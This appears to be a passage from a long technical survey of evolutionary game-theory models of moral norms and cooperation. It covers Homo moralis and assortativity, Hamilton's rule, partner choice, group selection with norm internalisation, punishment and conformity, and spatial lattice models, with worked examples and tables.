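When R+P is larger than S+T, universalizability produces the same four types as compassion, with the same payoff matrix and conditions for invasion. Only the number of players of each type differs. The band that produces conditional cooperators is narrower under universalizability, which makes its greater success in the simulations hard to explain. In the game with R = 0.7 and P = 0.6, drift in a defecting population would on average produce 12.5% conditional cooperators under universalizability, compared with 50% under compassion.

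When S+T was larger than R+P, cooperation under universalizability never emerged from defection in the simulations, even under favourable conditions, but in some cases it survived if it was already common. Mintz and Fu argue that this is because a higher norm weight makes a player cooperate more without making others cooperate enough in return to offset the payoff the player gives up.

Under reciprocity and equity, cooperation never invaded, and defection always took over populations that started with cooperation. Since neither norm makes a player cooperate more than the partner's default, nobody starts cooperating in a defecting population. Among cooperators, players with lower norm weights cooperate less and earn more, so selection speeds up the decline of cooperation.

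### What the result depends on

The four-type matrix assumes that defectors have a default of defection. If defaults are fixed for life, as Mintz describes them in the thesis, and mutations can produce a payoff maximiser with a default of cooperation, the matrix needs a fifth type. This type earns T from cooperators and from both kinds of conditional cooperator, and P from defectors, so it does at least as well as any other type against every partner.

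Partners must also recognise defaults accurately. Suppose that K₀ players fail to recognise a cooperator with probability e and defect instead. A rare cooperator then does better than the defectors only if k(1−e) > (P−S)/(R−S). In the game with R = 0.7 and P = 0.6, a rare cooperator cannot spread if K₀ players make this mistake more than one time in seven, even if they make up the entire population.

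The process also requires conditional cooperators. In the donation game, compassion and universalizability produce none, leaving only cooperators and defectors. The weak-selection condition then becomes R + S > T + P, which no Prisoner's Dilemma satisfies. If the conditional band is narrow but not empty, conditional cooperators can still spread by drift, though mutations rarely produce them.

Finally, conditional cooperators must have no disadvantage when spreading among defectors, because cooperation depends on their spreading by drift. DiGiovanni and colleagues' small costs for working out a best reply would matter if conditional cooperators bore them and defectors did not. In a population of 100 with β = 1, a cost of 0.01 per meeting lowers a conditional cooperator's chance of taking over from 1% to about 0.6%. A cost of 0.05 lowers it to about 0.03%, so a takeover would take roughly 30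 times longer to occur than with no cost.

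## What changes when like meets like

Almost all the populations described so far were well mixed, so a cooperator was no more likely than a defector to meet another cooperator. People deal more often with relatives, neighbours and old schoolmates, who tend to share their values. If cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance, they receive more of the benefits of cooperation, and a norm that requires personal sacrifice can last even when nobody can see who follows it.

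### Homo moralis

When preferences are hidden and players meet at random, selection leaves only payoff maximisers and players who act like them. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo moralis*, asked what happens if players of the same type meet more often. They let every continuous utility function compete and found that selection favours this one:

u(x,y) = (1−k)·p(x,y) + k·p(x,x).

This is the utility of a player with Mintz and Fu's universalizability norm, with k in place of the norm weight v. Alger and Weibull call k the degree of morality. A player with k = 0 maximises payoff and is called *Homo oeconomicus*, while a player with k = 1 cares only about the norm and is called *Homo kantiensis*. Alger has since explained that they derived the function mathematically and then saw the link to Kant in its second term.

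Suppose a population consists of residents, who all have the same preference, and a few mutants with a different one. Assortativity, r, is the probability that a resident's partner is a resident minus the probability that a mutant's partner is a resident, in the limit as mutants become very rare. It is 0 if everyone meets at random and 1 if each type meets only itself. When mutants are very rare, residents almost always meet other residents, so a mutant meets another mutant with probability r and a resident with probability 1−r.

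Suppose that all residents use strategy x and a mutant uses z. The residents earn p(x,x), and the mutant earns on average

(1−r)·p(z,x) + r·p(z,z).

This is also the utility that a *Homo moralis* with k = r gets from choosing z against a partner who uses x. Residents with this degree of morality choose the strategy that maximises the expression, which equals p(x,x) at z = x. So no rare mutant can earn more than they do, whether or not the residents know that mutants exist. If the residents use any other strategy, some z gives a rare mutant more than p(x,x), and a mutant who always uses that z can invade.

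In the game where two people fish in the same lake, if r = 1/2, residents with k = 1/2 put in about 3.64 each and earn 16.53, compared with 16 each in a population of payoff maximisers. A payoff-maximising mutant among these residents puts in 4.04. It earns 16.73 against a resident but only 15.92 against another mutant. Since it meets each type half the time, it earns 16.32 on average, which is less than the residents earn, so the mutants die out.

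The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The population is very large, and players meet in pairs.
- Assortativity does not depend on which two types are present.
- Players know how common each type is, but not which type their partner is, and each type's strategy is a best reply given that knowledge.
- Payoffs and utilities change continuously with the strategies, and players can choose any strategy between two available ones. (Mixed strategies satisfy this.)

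Players with k = r are then stable against any mutant that would not be willing to act as they do, because they earn strictly more than the mutants in every equilibrium once the mutants are rare enough. *Homo Moralis*, the working version of the article (Alger and Weibull, 2012), gives two extra conditions for showing that another type is unstable. For every strategy there must be a possible mutant who always uses it, and there must be only one strategy that the residents would use among themselves. The theorem covers only one resident type and one mutant type at a time, so it doesn't explain why people differ in how moral they are.

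### The c/b rule

The threshold for universalizability in the donation game is c/b, so a player with degree of morality k cooperates with everyone if k is above c/b and with nobody if k is below it. Since the stable k equals r, a stable population cooperates when r > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, assortativity must be above one third, as the payoffs of rare mutants confirm:

| Assortativity r | Rare cooperator (resident defectors earn 0) | Rare defector (resident cooperators earn 2) |
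|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 3 |
| 1/4 | −0.25 | 2.25 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |

If r doesn't depend on how common each type is, cooperators always earn rb − c more than defectors, and the replicator equation becomes dq/dt = (rb−c)q(1−q). The benefit b, which had no effect in a well-mixed population, now affects whether cooperators spread and how fast. At r = 1/2, they rise from 1% to 99% of the population in about 18 units of time.

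The biologist William Hamilton arrived at the same condition, rb > c, in 1964. In Hamilton's rule, r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for half-siblings. A gene for helping can spread because relatives are likely to carry it too. With b = 3 and c = 1, selection favours helping a full sibling but not a half-sibling. Alger and Weibull call a player with k = r *Homo hamiltoniensis*.

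However, the donation game does not single out k = r. At r = 1/2, everyone with a degree of morality above one third cooperates and earns the same, so selection removes only those below it. Selection can distinguish k = 0.5 from k = 0.6 only in a game where small changes in k change behaviour, such as Alger and Weibull's example of a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 2. In a population where everyone has the same k, players cooperate with probability (4k−1)/(1+k), which rises from 0 at k = 1/4 to 1 at k = 2/3. If assortativity is 1/2, the stable population has k = 1/2 and cooperates two thirds of the time.

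Cooperation needs much more assortativity in other games. With T = 1, R = 0.7, P = 0.6 and S = 0, a rare defector among cooperators earns 1 − 0.4r, which is less than the cooperators' 0.7 only if r is above 0.75. Full siblings would not be related closely enough to keep cooperation stable in this game.

An altruist who gives weight α to the partner's payoff also cooperates in the donation game when α is above c/b, so altruism with α = r does as well there as morality with k = r. Alger uses the stag hunt to show that this is not true in general. Each of two hunters chooses between a hare, which always gives 1, and a stag, which in the version used here gives 2 if both choose it and 0 otherwise. When r = 0.4, altruists with α = 0.4 have an equilibrium in which each hunts the stag with probability 0.36 and earns about 0.90. A mutant who always hunts the stag earns about 1.23 and invades. Moral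 players with k = 0.4 instead all hunt stags or all hunt hares, and rare mutants do worse in both cases.

### Same utility, opposite predictions

Under random matching, r = 0, so the theorem leaves only payoff maximisers and players who act like them. Mintz and Fu used the same utility function and random matching, but found that cooperation could invade. In both models, players cannot see how much their partner cares about the norm.

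Mintz and Fu's players, unlike Alger and Weibull's, see their partner's default strategy before they choose. In the game with R = 0.7 and P = 0.6, universalizers with a norm weight of 0.8 are conditional cooperators. When a payoff maximiser enters a population of them in Alger and Weibull's model, the residents know only that nearly everyone cooperates, so they cooperate with the newcomer, who earns 1 while they earn 0.7. In Mintz and Fu's model, the residents see that the newcomer defects by default, so they defect too, and the newcomer earns only 0.6. Selection favours the newcomer in the first model and the residents in the second, although the utility function, norm weight and payoffs are the same.

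The donation game confirms this explanation. Universalizers in this game choose without regard to what their partner does, so seeing the partner's default doesn't change their choice. Those with a weight above one third cooperate even with a visible defector, who earns 3 from them while they earn 2 from each other. Under random matching, both models therefore predict that selection favours payoff maximisers in the donation game. Their results differ only for games with R+P > S+T, where universalizability produces conditional cooperators.

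Players in Mintz and Fu's model meet at random, but the conditional cooperators ensure that the benefits of cooperation go mainly to those who cooperate. *Using Social Network Methods to Test for Assortment of Prosociality* argues that this is true of every successful model of cooperation, including those based on kinship, reciprocity and competition between cultural groups. Assortative matching achieves it without any information about the partner, so it is more robust than conditional cooperation when people can hide their intentions, but it requires a reason for similar people to meet.

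### Family, school and migration

Alger and Weibull worked out r for several situations. The reasoning is simplest for siblings who each inherit their preference from one parent chosen at random. A child with a rare preference inherited it from one parent, and the other parent almost certainly doesn't have it. The sibling inherits from the same parent half the time, so r = 1/2. The last column of the table applies the c/b rule with b = 3 and c = 1.

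| Who interacts | Assortativity r | Cooperation is stable if |
|---|---|---|
| Full siblings | 1/2 | always |
| Half-siblings | 1/4 | never |
| Siblings, when a share d of couples separate after one child and have the next with someone else | 1/2 − d/4 | d is below 67% |
| Full siblings who each copy a parent with probability q and otherwise a random adult | q²/2 | q is above 82% |
| Business partners, a share s of whom went to the same school | s | s is above 33% |
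| Pairs of hunters, when a share m of young men move to another community after their training | (1−m)² | m is below 42% |

The last two rows depend on teaching. Each school or community teaches one set of values, so when one adopts something new, all its pupils learn it. For the hunters, the working version gives r = 1−m, but the steps of its proof lead to (1−m)², because two hunters share training only if neither has moved. If 30% of young men move, r is 0.49 rather than 0.7. Alger and Weibull add that custom often decides whether the bride or the groom moves at marriage, so men and women may have evolved different preferences.

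Influences from outside the family can also undermine cooperation between siblings. If each child copies a parent 80% of the time and a random adult otherwise, r falls from 0.5 to 0.32, which is slightly too low to sustain cooperation.

The theorem also implies that one person can have several degrees of morality. The same person should be quite moral with relatives at home and quite selfish with strangers at the market. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) similarly suggests that people should be less moral in markets than in business partnerships or when writing papers together, if markets match people less assortatively.

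### Can assortativity be taken as given?

In all these examples, r is a fixed number that players cannot influence. This is reasonable for siblings, who do not choose each other, but less so for business partners. At r = 1/2, defectors among cooperators earn 1.5 in the donation game because half of their partners are other defectors. They would earn 3 if they dealt only with cooperators, so they have an incentive to avoid each other, for instance by pretending to share the cooperators' values. Assortativity protects cooperation only as long as defectors cannot do this. In their 2018 survey, Alger and Weibull name mimicry and partner choice among the subjects that need more research.

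Kinship avoids this problem but raises another. Assortativity is likely to be highest in families, but relatives know each other well, so the assumption of hidden preferences is least plausible there. Alger suggests that models with visible preferences may suit families better. In those models, the stable weight on a partner's payoff usually differs from r. It is below r when one person's effort makes the other's less productive, and above r when it makes the other's more productive. Applying Alger and Weibull's condition to two siblings fishing in the lake gives a stable weight of about 0.23 instead of 0.5, because when one sibling is known to be generous, the other fishes more.

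Limited migration keeps people with the same values together, but it also makes them compete for the same land and food, so a person who helps a neighbour may be strengthening a rival of their own children. Alger acknowledges that the basic model leaves out population structure, and that in richer models relatedness can depend on migration rates and even on people's strategies.

### Choosing a partner

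Some researchers have tried to explain assortativity instead of assuming it. Jonathan Newton let it evolve in a 2017 model, in which players with Kantian preferences could prevail if they also matched only with one another. In the August 2026 version of *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, Ziwei Wang and Jiabin Wu go further and derive matching from players' preferences. They call an outcome stable if each pair has an agreement that neither partner wants to break and no two people would both prefer to leave their partners for each other. An agreement may include tossing a coin to decide who does what. The average payoffs in stable outcomes then determine which preferences spread.

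They call a preference dominant if players who have it never earn less on average than players with any other preference, whatever the shares of the two types. Their findings for visible preferences are as follows:

- Selfish players are dominant only if an agreement between selfish players can achieve the highest possible total payoff. In a Prisoner's Dilemma this never happens, since selfish players always defect.
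- Players who maximise the pair's total payoff are dominant only if every way of reaching the highest total gives both partners the same. Otherwise, they may accept the worse role again and again. In one example, they earn 2 and their partners 8.
- Players who insist on the highest total, and only then care about their own share, are dominant in every game. Wang and Wu call them "morally constrained selfish". If they get less than half of the total, two of them can leave their partners, pair up and toss a coin for the better role.
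- Players who maximise the total with their own type, and get no utility from anyone else, are also dominant in every game. Wang and Wu call them "parochial efficient".

A preference for maximising a weighted sum of one's own and one's partner's payoffs, with less weight on the partner's, is not dominant in every game. Players who give their partner's payoff half the weight of their own cooperate in the donation game when b = 3 and c = 1, but defect when b = 1.5 and c = 1. In the second case, a parochial type that cooperates with its own kind would drive them out.

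If preferences are hidden, players can see only labels that carry some information about a person's type. Parochial efficient players are still dominant, but morally constrained selfish players can lose their advantage, for example in the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1, R = 0.2, P = 0.1 and S = 0, where the total payoff is highest when exactly one partner cooperates. A player who leaves a bad match risks ending up with an impostor who refuses to share the roles fairly. Parochial players lose nothing by taking this risk because they get no utility from outsiders anyway.

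Wang and Wu use a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 1 to illustrate how a search of this kind can begin. Half of the players maximise the total payoff, half are selfish, nobody can tell them apart, and everyone defects. Suppose that a total-maximiser offers to cooperate with anyone of the same type. If the new partner is also a total-maximiser, the total rises from 6 to 8. If the partner is selfish and defects, the total stays at 1 + 5 = 6. The offer is therefore worth making for a total-maximiser, even though their own expected payoff falls from 3 to 2.5, so universal defection is not stable in this population.

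When parochial efficient players are present, every stable outcome matches people only with others who have the same label, so complete assortativity arises without being assumed. The parochial players benefit, rather than *Homo kantiensis*, the type that Alger and Weibull's theorem would favour at r = 1. In the game with T = 1 and R = 0.2, two Kantian players randomise independently and earn 0.33 each, while two parochial players toss a coin to decide who cooperates and earn 0.5 each on average.

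These results depend on people searching for partners at no cost and correctly understanding the labels. Wang and Wu also describe only the stable outcomes, not how a population would reach them.

Their model even allows cooperation when individuals avoid partners of their own type. In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, with T = 5 and R = 4, suppose there are two types of player, who care about a partner's payoff only if the partner is of the other type. If the types are equally common, everyone pairs with the other type, cooperates and earns 4, and no new type can earn more. If one type becomes too common, its surplus members have to pair with each other. They defect and earn 3, which lowers their type's average payoff, so the type shrinks until the two are equally common again.

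## Competition between groups and internalised norms

In the models so far, people interact in pairs, so a conditional cooperator can defect against one partner without affecting anyone else. This is harder in a group. If twenty people are repairing a dam and one of them stops working because a neighbour is idle, the other eighteen suffer too. Many researchers have therefore looked for another advantage of following norms. A group whose members follow a norm that lowers their own payoffs may outgrow or defeat groups whose members don't.

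### Free-riding in a group

Suppose 16 people can each pay 1 into a common fund, which triples the money and divides it equally among all 16. Each contribution returns 3/16, or about 0.19, to the person who made it, so contributing costs that person a net 0.81 whatever the others do. Each person earns 2 if everyone contributes and 0 if nobody does. But a single free-rider among 15 contributors earns 2.81, while each contributor earns 1.81.

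The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that self-interested people would not contribute to a common good unless their group was quite small or something forced them to. Ostrom (2000) recounts in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* that this became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Similarly, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) argue in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* that saving effort when there is nothing to gain from it is probably the default for any organism, so a theory of group cooperation has to identify what selects against free-riding.

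### Selection at two levels

Competition between groups can sustain cooperation, but only while groups differ. Suppose that cooperation passes from parent to child, and that 80% of people cooperate in half of the groups and 20% in the other half. Each group founds new groups in proportion to its number of cooperators, but within every group a defector leaves 1.5 times as many children as a cooperator. After each round of selection, half of all members move to a random group.

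| Stage | Share cooperating in the first kind of group | In the second kind | In the whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| After selection | 73% | 14% | 61% |
| After half of the members move | 67% | 38% | 61% |
| After selection in the next generation | 57% | 29% | 54% |

In the first generation, cooperation falls within every group but rises in the population as a whole, because the more cooperative groups make up 80% of all groups by the end. Migration then halves the difference between the more and less cooperative groups. In the next generation, competition between groups is too weak to offset the losses within them, so cooperation declines in the population. This is the standard objection to explaining altruism by group selection.

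### An inherited capacity to internalise norms

Models of norm internalisation apply the indirect evolutionary approach to groups. In *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, Gavrilets and Richerson (2017) model people who inherit a number η between 0 and 1 that measures how readily they internalise norms. These people choose their actions afresh in each generation. Their groups face collective tasks, either struggles against the environment or contests with neighbouring groups.

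Lozano, Gavrilets and Sánchez (2020), in *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, reuse much of the model and state it in full. In the contest between groups, a member's payoff in each round is

π = b·X/X̄ − c·x,

where x is 1 for a contributor and 0 for a free-rider, X is the number of contributors in the group, and X̄ is the average of X over all groups. Leaving out punishment, the member's utility is

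u = (1−η)·π + η·v·x,

where v is the value that the norm puts on contributing. A generation then runs as follows:

- In each of 40 rounds, members contribute or not and receive their payoffs.
- After a round, each member may reconsider. Those who do so choose the action with the highest utility, on the assumption that everyone else will repeat their last action. This is called myopic (short-sighted) optimisation. Lozano and colleagues let members reconsider with a probability of 75% and make them act at random 10% of the time.
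- Each group in the next generation descends from an existing group, chosen with probability proportional to its total contributions.
- Within the chosen group, members become parents with probability proportional to their own fitness, which depends on their payoffs. Children inherit η with occasional mutations.
- Half of the children move to other groups.

Lozano and colleagues simulated 500 groups with b = c = v = 1. They started with η between 0 and 0.05, so almost everyone was close to a payoff maximiser.

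In groups of 8 where half of the population contributes, the average group has 4 contributors. One more contributor raises each member's payoff by 1/4, so the contributor loses 0.75 while the group gains 1. This gain comes at the expense of other groups, because the average payoff in the population is b − cp, where p is the share of people who contribute. The average is 0.5 if half of all people contribute and 0 if everyone does. Cooperation within groups can therefore spread even though it lowers the average payoff.

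A person contributes if the net cost is less than vη/(1−η). With v = 1, the largest cost that people will accept is:

| η | Largest net cost accepted |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 1 | any cost |

Gavrilets and Richerson found that internalisation evolved under a wide range of conditions, usually to intermediate levels. Some populations also contained a few "undersocialized" people, who were immune to norms, and a few "oversocialized" people, who would make extreme sacrifices for their group whatever the cost. The table suggests one reason why oversocialized people can persist. If ordinary tasks never cost more than 1, people with η = 0.6 and η = 0.9 behave the same way except in an emergency.

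*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* points out that the model's result assumes people can already learn social norms by reinforcement. The model therefore explains why people might have come to care more about norms, but not how they became able to learn them.

### Why norms about punishment work better

Members of these groups can also punish free-riders at a cost to themselves. Gavrilets and Richerson found that internalisation evolved much more easily, and affected behaviour more, when the norm promoted punishment. Norms that promoted only participation were not effective.

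A norm of contributing changes the behaviour only of those who have internalised it, whereas a norm of punishing also changes the behaviour of the people being punished. Suppose contributing lowers a player's payoff by a net 0.9 and each punisher takes 0.15 from every free-rider. With seven punishers in the group, a free-rider loses 1.05, so even someone with η = 0 will contribute. Punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff while the whole group shares the benefit, so payoff maximisers leave it to others. Punishment therefore requires some members who care about the norm for its own sake.

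Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, reran the model with 500 groups of 16 people over 30,000 generations. They gave contributing and punishing separate values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and tried all 121 combinations, compared with nine in the original study. In the favourable region, the average η settled between 0.2 and 0.4, more than 80% of people contributed, and between 30% and 50% punished. These societies consisted of "vigilantes", who had strongly internalised the norm, and selfish people, who contributed to avoid punishment.

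Fewer people contributed when the norm placed a high value on contributing. When contributing had a value of 1 and punishing a value of 0.5, only about 3% of people contributed. Kido and Takezawa suggest that free-riders exploit those who internalise such a norm. With a net cost of 0.9, for example, a person needs η above 0.64 to contribute without any threat of punishment if the norm's value is 0.5, but only above 0.47 if its value is 1. The stronger norm therefore leads more people to contribute in groups where nobody else does, and selection removes them before punishers become common.

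Kido and Takezawa conclude that cooperation evolves only if the value of punishing is sufficiently larger than the value of contributing. This condition is too strict, since cooperation also evolved reliably in their main example, where both values were 0.5.

### Guilt as internal punishment

*Internalizing cooperative norms in group-structured populations* (Akçay and Van Cleve, 2021) models people who feel guilt when they fall short of a cooperative norm, with both the norm and the strength of the guilt evolving. If guilt eventually levels off as the shortfall grows, internalisation can evolve without external punishment. If guilt keeps escalating, internalisation requires external punishment, but when that is present, the norms are stronger and people cooperate more.

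A calculation separate from their model shows how differently the two kinds of guilt affect behaviour. Suppose each unit of effort costs 1 and someone falls short of the norm by d. Escalating guilt is 1.2d², the squared form in the five-term utility described earlier, and guilt that levels off is 1.2(1 − exp(−5d)).

| Norm | Effort if guilt levels off | Effort if guilt escalates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1 | 0.58 |
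| 2 units | 0 | 1.58 |

If guilt levels off as people fall further short of a norm, they obey a modest norm in full and abandon a demanding one completely, because beyond a certain point, doing even less adds almost no guilt. If guilt instead rises faster the further they fall short, they never comply fully here, but a more demanding norm still leads to more effort.

### Fights and rank

In the models so far, group members share the product of their work equally. Lozano and colleagues added fights over that product and removed punishment. Every member starts with a score of 0. Everyone fights at least once in each round, and the person with the higher score wins 90% of the time. The winner takes the loser's payoff from that round and gains a point, and the loser loses a point.

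People with low scores expect to lose what they earn, so the payoff term in their utility is multiplied by F = 1/(1+exp(−0.5r)), where r is the score. This factor is 0.5 at a score of 0 and nearly 0 at a score of −10. The results depended on whether scores could grow without limit:

| Scores | Groups of 8 | Groups of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | About 50% contribute, η stays very low | Contributions rise to about 90% in each generation, then fall to 50%; η stays very low |
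| Kept between 0 and the group size | 70–90% contribute, η reaches about 0.4 | Contributions fall to near 50% in each generation, η is lower |
| Fade over time | Contributions and η rise as scores fade faster | Contributions are very high, but η falls as scores fade faster |

With unlimited scores, early winners keep winning. In small groups, the bottom half contribute while the top half free-ride, and the few people at the bottom who care about the norm have too little to reproduce. The bottom half contribute because F shrinks the whole payoff term until the norm outweighs it. Lozano and colleagues attribute these contributions to material interest, but F multiplies the cost of contributing as well as the benefit, so it cannot make contributing materially worthwhile. When half of the population contributes, someone with a score of −10 contributes if η is above 0.005, while someone with a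 score of 10 needs 0.43. Even the tiny values of η at the start of the simulation are therefore enough to make people at the bottom contribute.

When scores have limits, people move up and down during their lives and their lifetime payoffs differ less, so those who contribute while at the bottom can still have children. If 80% of people contribute in a group of 8, a person with the lowest score contributes only if η is above 0.30, and a person with the highest score only if it is above 0.45. Someone with η = 0.4 would therefore contribute at the lowest score and free-ride at the highest. Lozano and colleagues suggest that a changing hierarchy can play the role that punishment plays in Gavrilets and Richerson's model.

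The high contributions in large groups with fading scores are harder to explain. Most people in these groups have a score of 0. When nearly everyone contributes, the utility function predicts that such a person will contribute only if η is above 0.32, yet Lozano and colleagues report very little internalisation. The simulations lasted only 10,000 rounds, or 250 generations. In one of Kido and Takezawa's examples, η took more than 1,000 generations to rise, so some of the low η values might have increased in longer runs.

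### Conformity borrowed from elsewhere

Kido and Takezawa also let people inherit two separate sensitivities. One, a, applies to the injunctive norm, which values contributing and punishing, and the other, d, to the descriptive norm, which is whatever most of the group does. The utility has three parts, with weights proportional to

- (1−a)(1−d) for payoff,
- a for the injunctive norm,
- d for conformity.

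A person with a = d = 0.3 gives payoff 45% of the weight and each norm about 27.5%. Conformity rewards people for matching others, so if 80% of the other members contribute, contributing scores 0.8 and free-riding 0.2. If only 20% contribute, the scores are reversed. Conformity can therefore support free-riding just as well as cooperation, while the injunctive norm supports only cooperation and punishment.

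When both sensitivities started near zero, conformity never evolved, and the results were almost the same as without it. But people may have been conformists before they faced such dilemmas, since copying the majority is a good way to learn which foods or tools work in a new place. Biologists use the term exaptation for a trait that evolved for one purpose and later serves another, such as feathers, which birds used for warmth before they used them to fly. Kido and Takezawa represented exapted conformity by starting d at an average of 0.3.

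Cooperation then evolved under many more norms. With values of 1 for contributing and 0.5 for punishing, the share of contributors rose from about 3% to over 70%. Even when the injunctive norm gave no value to either, about 60% contributed. The simulations ended in two kinds of society:

| | Average sensitivity to conformity | Share who punish |
|---|---|---|
| Held together by punishment | 0.14 | 48% |
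| Held together by conformity | 0.43 | 10% |

Societies held together by punishment had more cooperation than those held together by conformity. They were also more stable, because conformity sustains cooperation only while most members cooperate. In many simulations, a society held together by conformity turned into one held together by punishment. In one example, conformity supported cooperation for about 300 generations before cooperation fell to around 50%. Groups of punishers then appeared, and by about generation 2,500 nearly every group both cooperated and punished, while conformity had almost disappeared. Conformity had made groups differ from one another, which allowed competition to favour some groups over others until the punishment norm took hold.

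This depends on the children's first action, which is random in these simulations. When Kido and Takezawa let children start with their parents' actions instead, conformity was so strong that cooperation could not emerge once free-riding was established.

### Migration and the strength of group selection

Half the members in these simulations migrate each generation, the same rate at which group selection failed in the earlier example with inherited cooperation. Handley and Mathew (2020) describe the usual reply, that migration erodes genetic differences between groups but may leave cultural differences intact because newcomers adopt local practices. They call the wider theory, cultural group selection, controversial.

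Kido and Takezawa tested this reply by measuring how much groups differed in cooperation, on a scale from 0 (all groups have the same share of cooperators) to 1 (each group consists entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors). As internalisation spread, the difference in cooperation rose sharply while the genetic difference stayed small. A newcomer to a group with many punishers contributes to avoid punishment, whatever their own η. The migration rate is also higher than among actual hunter-gatherers, which makes the test harder in that respect.

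In the simulations, a group's chance of being copied is proportional to its number of cooperative acts, so a group of 16 cooperators is 16 times as likely to be copied as a group with one. The cost of cooperating does not reduce that chance. These conditions favour cooperation, and real competition between groups may be much weaker.

The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis needed less group selection in a model summarised in SIUE's *Socialization*, a set of university lecture notes. The capacity to internalise norms first spreads because some norms benefit the person who follows them. Once people have it, they can also take on altruistic norms, provided that the influence of adults other than their parents is strong enough to outweigh the disadvantage of following them. That influence must be stronger still if people tend to abandon norms that leave them worse off. Weak group selection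 is then enough to favour groups with altruistic norms. In the simulation, members of a wholly altruistic group were on average only 5% fitter than members of a wholly selfish one.

Other researchers doubt that group selection is this central. Krasnow and colleagues argue that cooperation in groups can evolve without it. Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017), in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, argue that theorists have emphasised competition between groups because they have said too little about what happens within them. On their account, rules largely reflect which members can enforce the rules they prefer. This is a serious problem for the simulations described here, in which the modeller chooses the norm's content and it never changes. Kido and Takezawa accept this limitation and give the Reformation as an example of conflict between societies with different norms.

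Whether people inherit η is also open to question. Heyes argues in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that people do not genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for processing rules, and that cultural evolution explains the evidence better. If people learn their sensitivity to norms, it could change within a lifetime, and newcomers could acquire it from their new group along with the local customs.

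## Models in which satisfying a norm counts as success

People who learn their norms need not judge a way of life by its payoff alone. In nearly all the models so far, players chose by utility, but payoff determined who had offspring or imitators. In other models, utility determines that too. Players keep or copy whatever satisfies them most, and following a norm can itself be satisfying, so norm-following can persist or spread without raising material payoff.

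Ben earned 1 by defecting, while Ann earned 0 by cooperating. Ann's utility was 0.4 because she cared about Ben's payoff, and Ben's utility was 0.6. At a selection strength of β = 1, Ann copies Ben with a probability of 73% if she compares payoffs and 55% if she compares utilities.

Whether it is reasonable to assume that satisfying a norm counts as success depends on whether genes or behaviours are spreading. Szabó and Fáth point out that the replicator equation suits biology, where payoff means offspring, but that social and economic applications may need other rules. A gene for guilt cannot spread just because its carriers have a clear conscience, but someone deciding whether to keep giving to charity can take into account how giving feels. People know their own satisfaction much better than anyone else's, so the assumption is most plausible when players compare their own options and least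 plausible when they copy others who seem content.

Counting norm satisfaction as success can build cooperation into the model's assumptions. If the norm has enough weight, cooperating brings more utility than defecting, so a rule that spreads high-utility strategies will spread cooperation. Such a model can still show how much weight the norm needs, what patterns of behaviour result, and whether people keep caring about the norm when their motives can change too.

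### Neighbours on a lattice

Szabó and Szolnoki (2011), in *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games*, placed players on a square lattice, like the squares of a chessboard whose opposite edges are joined. Each player cooperates or defects with all four nearest neighbours. For each neighbour, the player's utility is

(1−Q) × own payoff + Q × neighbour's payoff,

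and the player adds up the four results. This is the compassion norm with Q as the norm weight. Everyone has the same Q, and it never changes.

At each step, a randomly chosen player works out what their utility would be if they switched to the other action while their neighbours stayed the same. If the present utility is U and the alternative is U′, the player switches with probability

1 / (1 + exp((U−U′)/K)).

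The noise level K was 0.25 in the main simulations. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a defector who starts cooperating loses 4 in total and gives the neighbours 12. At this noise level, the defector switches with a probability of about 4% if Q = 0.2 and more than 99% if Q = 1/3. Players don't copy each other, so each needs to know only their own utility.

The simulations used lattices of at least 400 by 400 players, starting with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors in random positions. Szabó and Szolnoki also worked out where one long-run pattern gives way to another when noise is very low. Their boundaries can be rewritten in terms of the compassion thresholds c₁ and c₀, above which a player cooperates with a cooperator and with a defector respectively:

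| Game | Everyone defects | Chessboard pattern | Everyone cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game, b = 3, c = 1 | Q below 0.25 | never | Q above 0.25 |
| T = 1, R = 0.7, P = 0.6, S = 0 | Q below 0.45 | never | Q above 0.45 |
| T = 1, R = 0.2, P = 0.1, S = 0 | Q below 0.1 | Q from 0.1 to 0.8 | Q above 0.8 |

In the second game, players with Q between 0.3 and 0.6 are conditional cooperators, so a region of cooperators and a region of defectors can each sustain itself. Which region expands depends on the players at the border who have two cooperating and two defecting neighbours. They cooperate if Q is above 0.45, halfway between the two thresholds.

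In the third game, players with intermediate Q do the opposite of their neighbours. Because they move one at a time, they settle into a chessboard of cooperators and defectors. The average payoff per meeting is then 0.5, compared with 0.2 if everyone cooperated, but every defector earns 1 and every cooperator earns 0. Cooperators who cared only about payoff would switch to defection, and everyone would then earn 0.1.

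With Q = 0, everyone defects in every Prisoner's Dilemma, so the cooperation in this model comes from concern for others, not from having fixed neighbours. With Q = 1/2, the population reaches the highest possible total payoff in every game studied. More altruism can lower the total. With Q = 1, players in the third game all cooperate and earn 0.2, and in some games outside the Prisoner's Dilemma the outcome is as bad as it is among selfish players. Szabó and Szolnoki call this the "lovers' dilemma" and illustrate it with O. Henry's story in which a husband pawns his watch to buy combs for his wife's hair, while she sells her hair to buy a fob for his watch.

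### Choosing whether to care

Since Q is fixed, that model cannot show whether concern for others would last. Szabó, Szolnoki and Czakó (2013), in *Coexistence of fraternity and egoism for spatial social dilemmas*, let players change their attitude as well as their action. An egoist's utility is their own payoff, and a fraternal player's utility is the average of their own payoff and the neighbour's, which corresponds to Q = 1/2. A player considers a new combination of action and attitude and adopts it with a probability that depends on the gain in utility.

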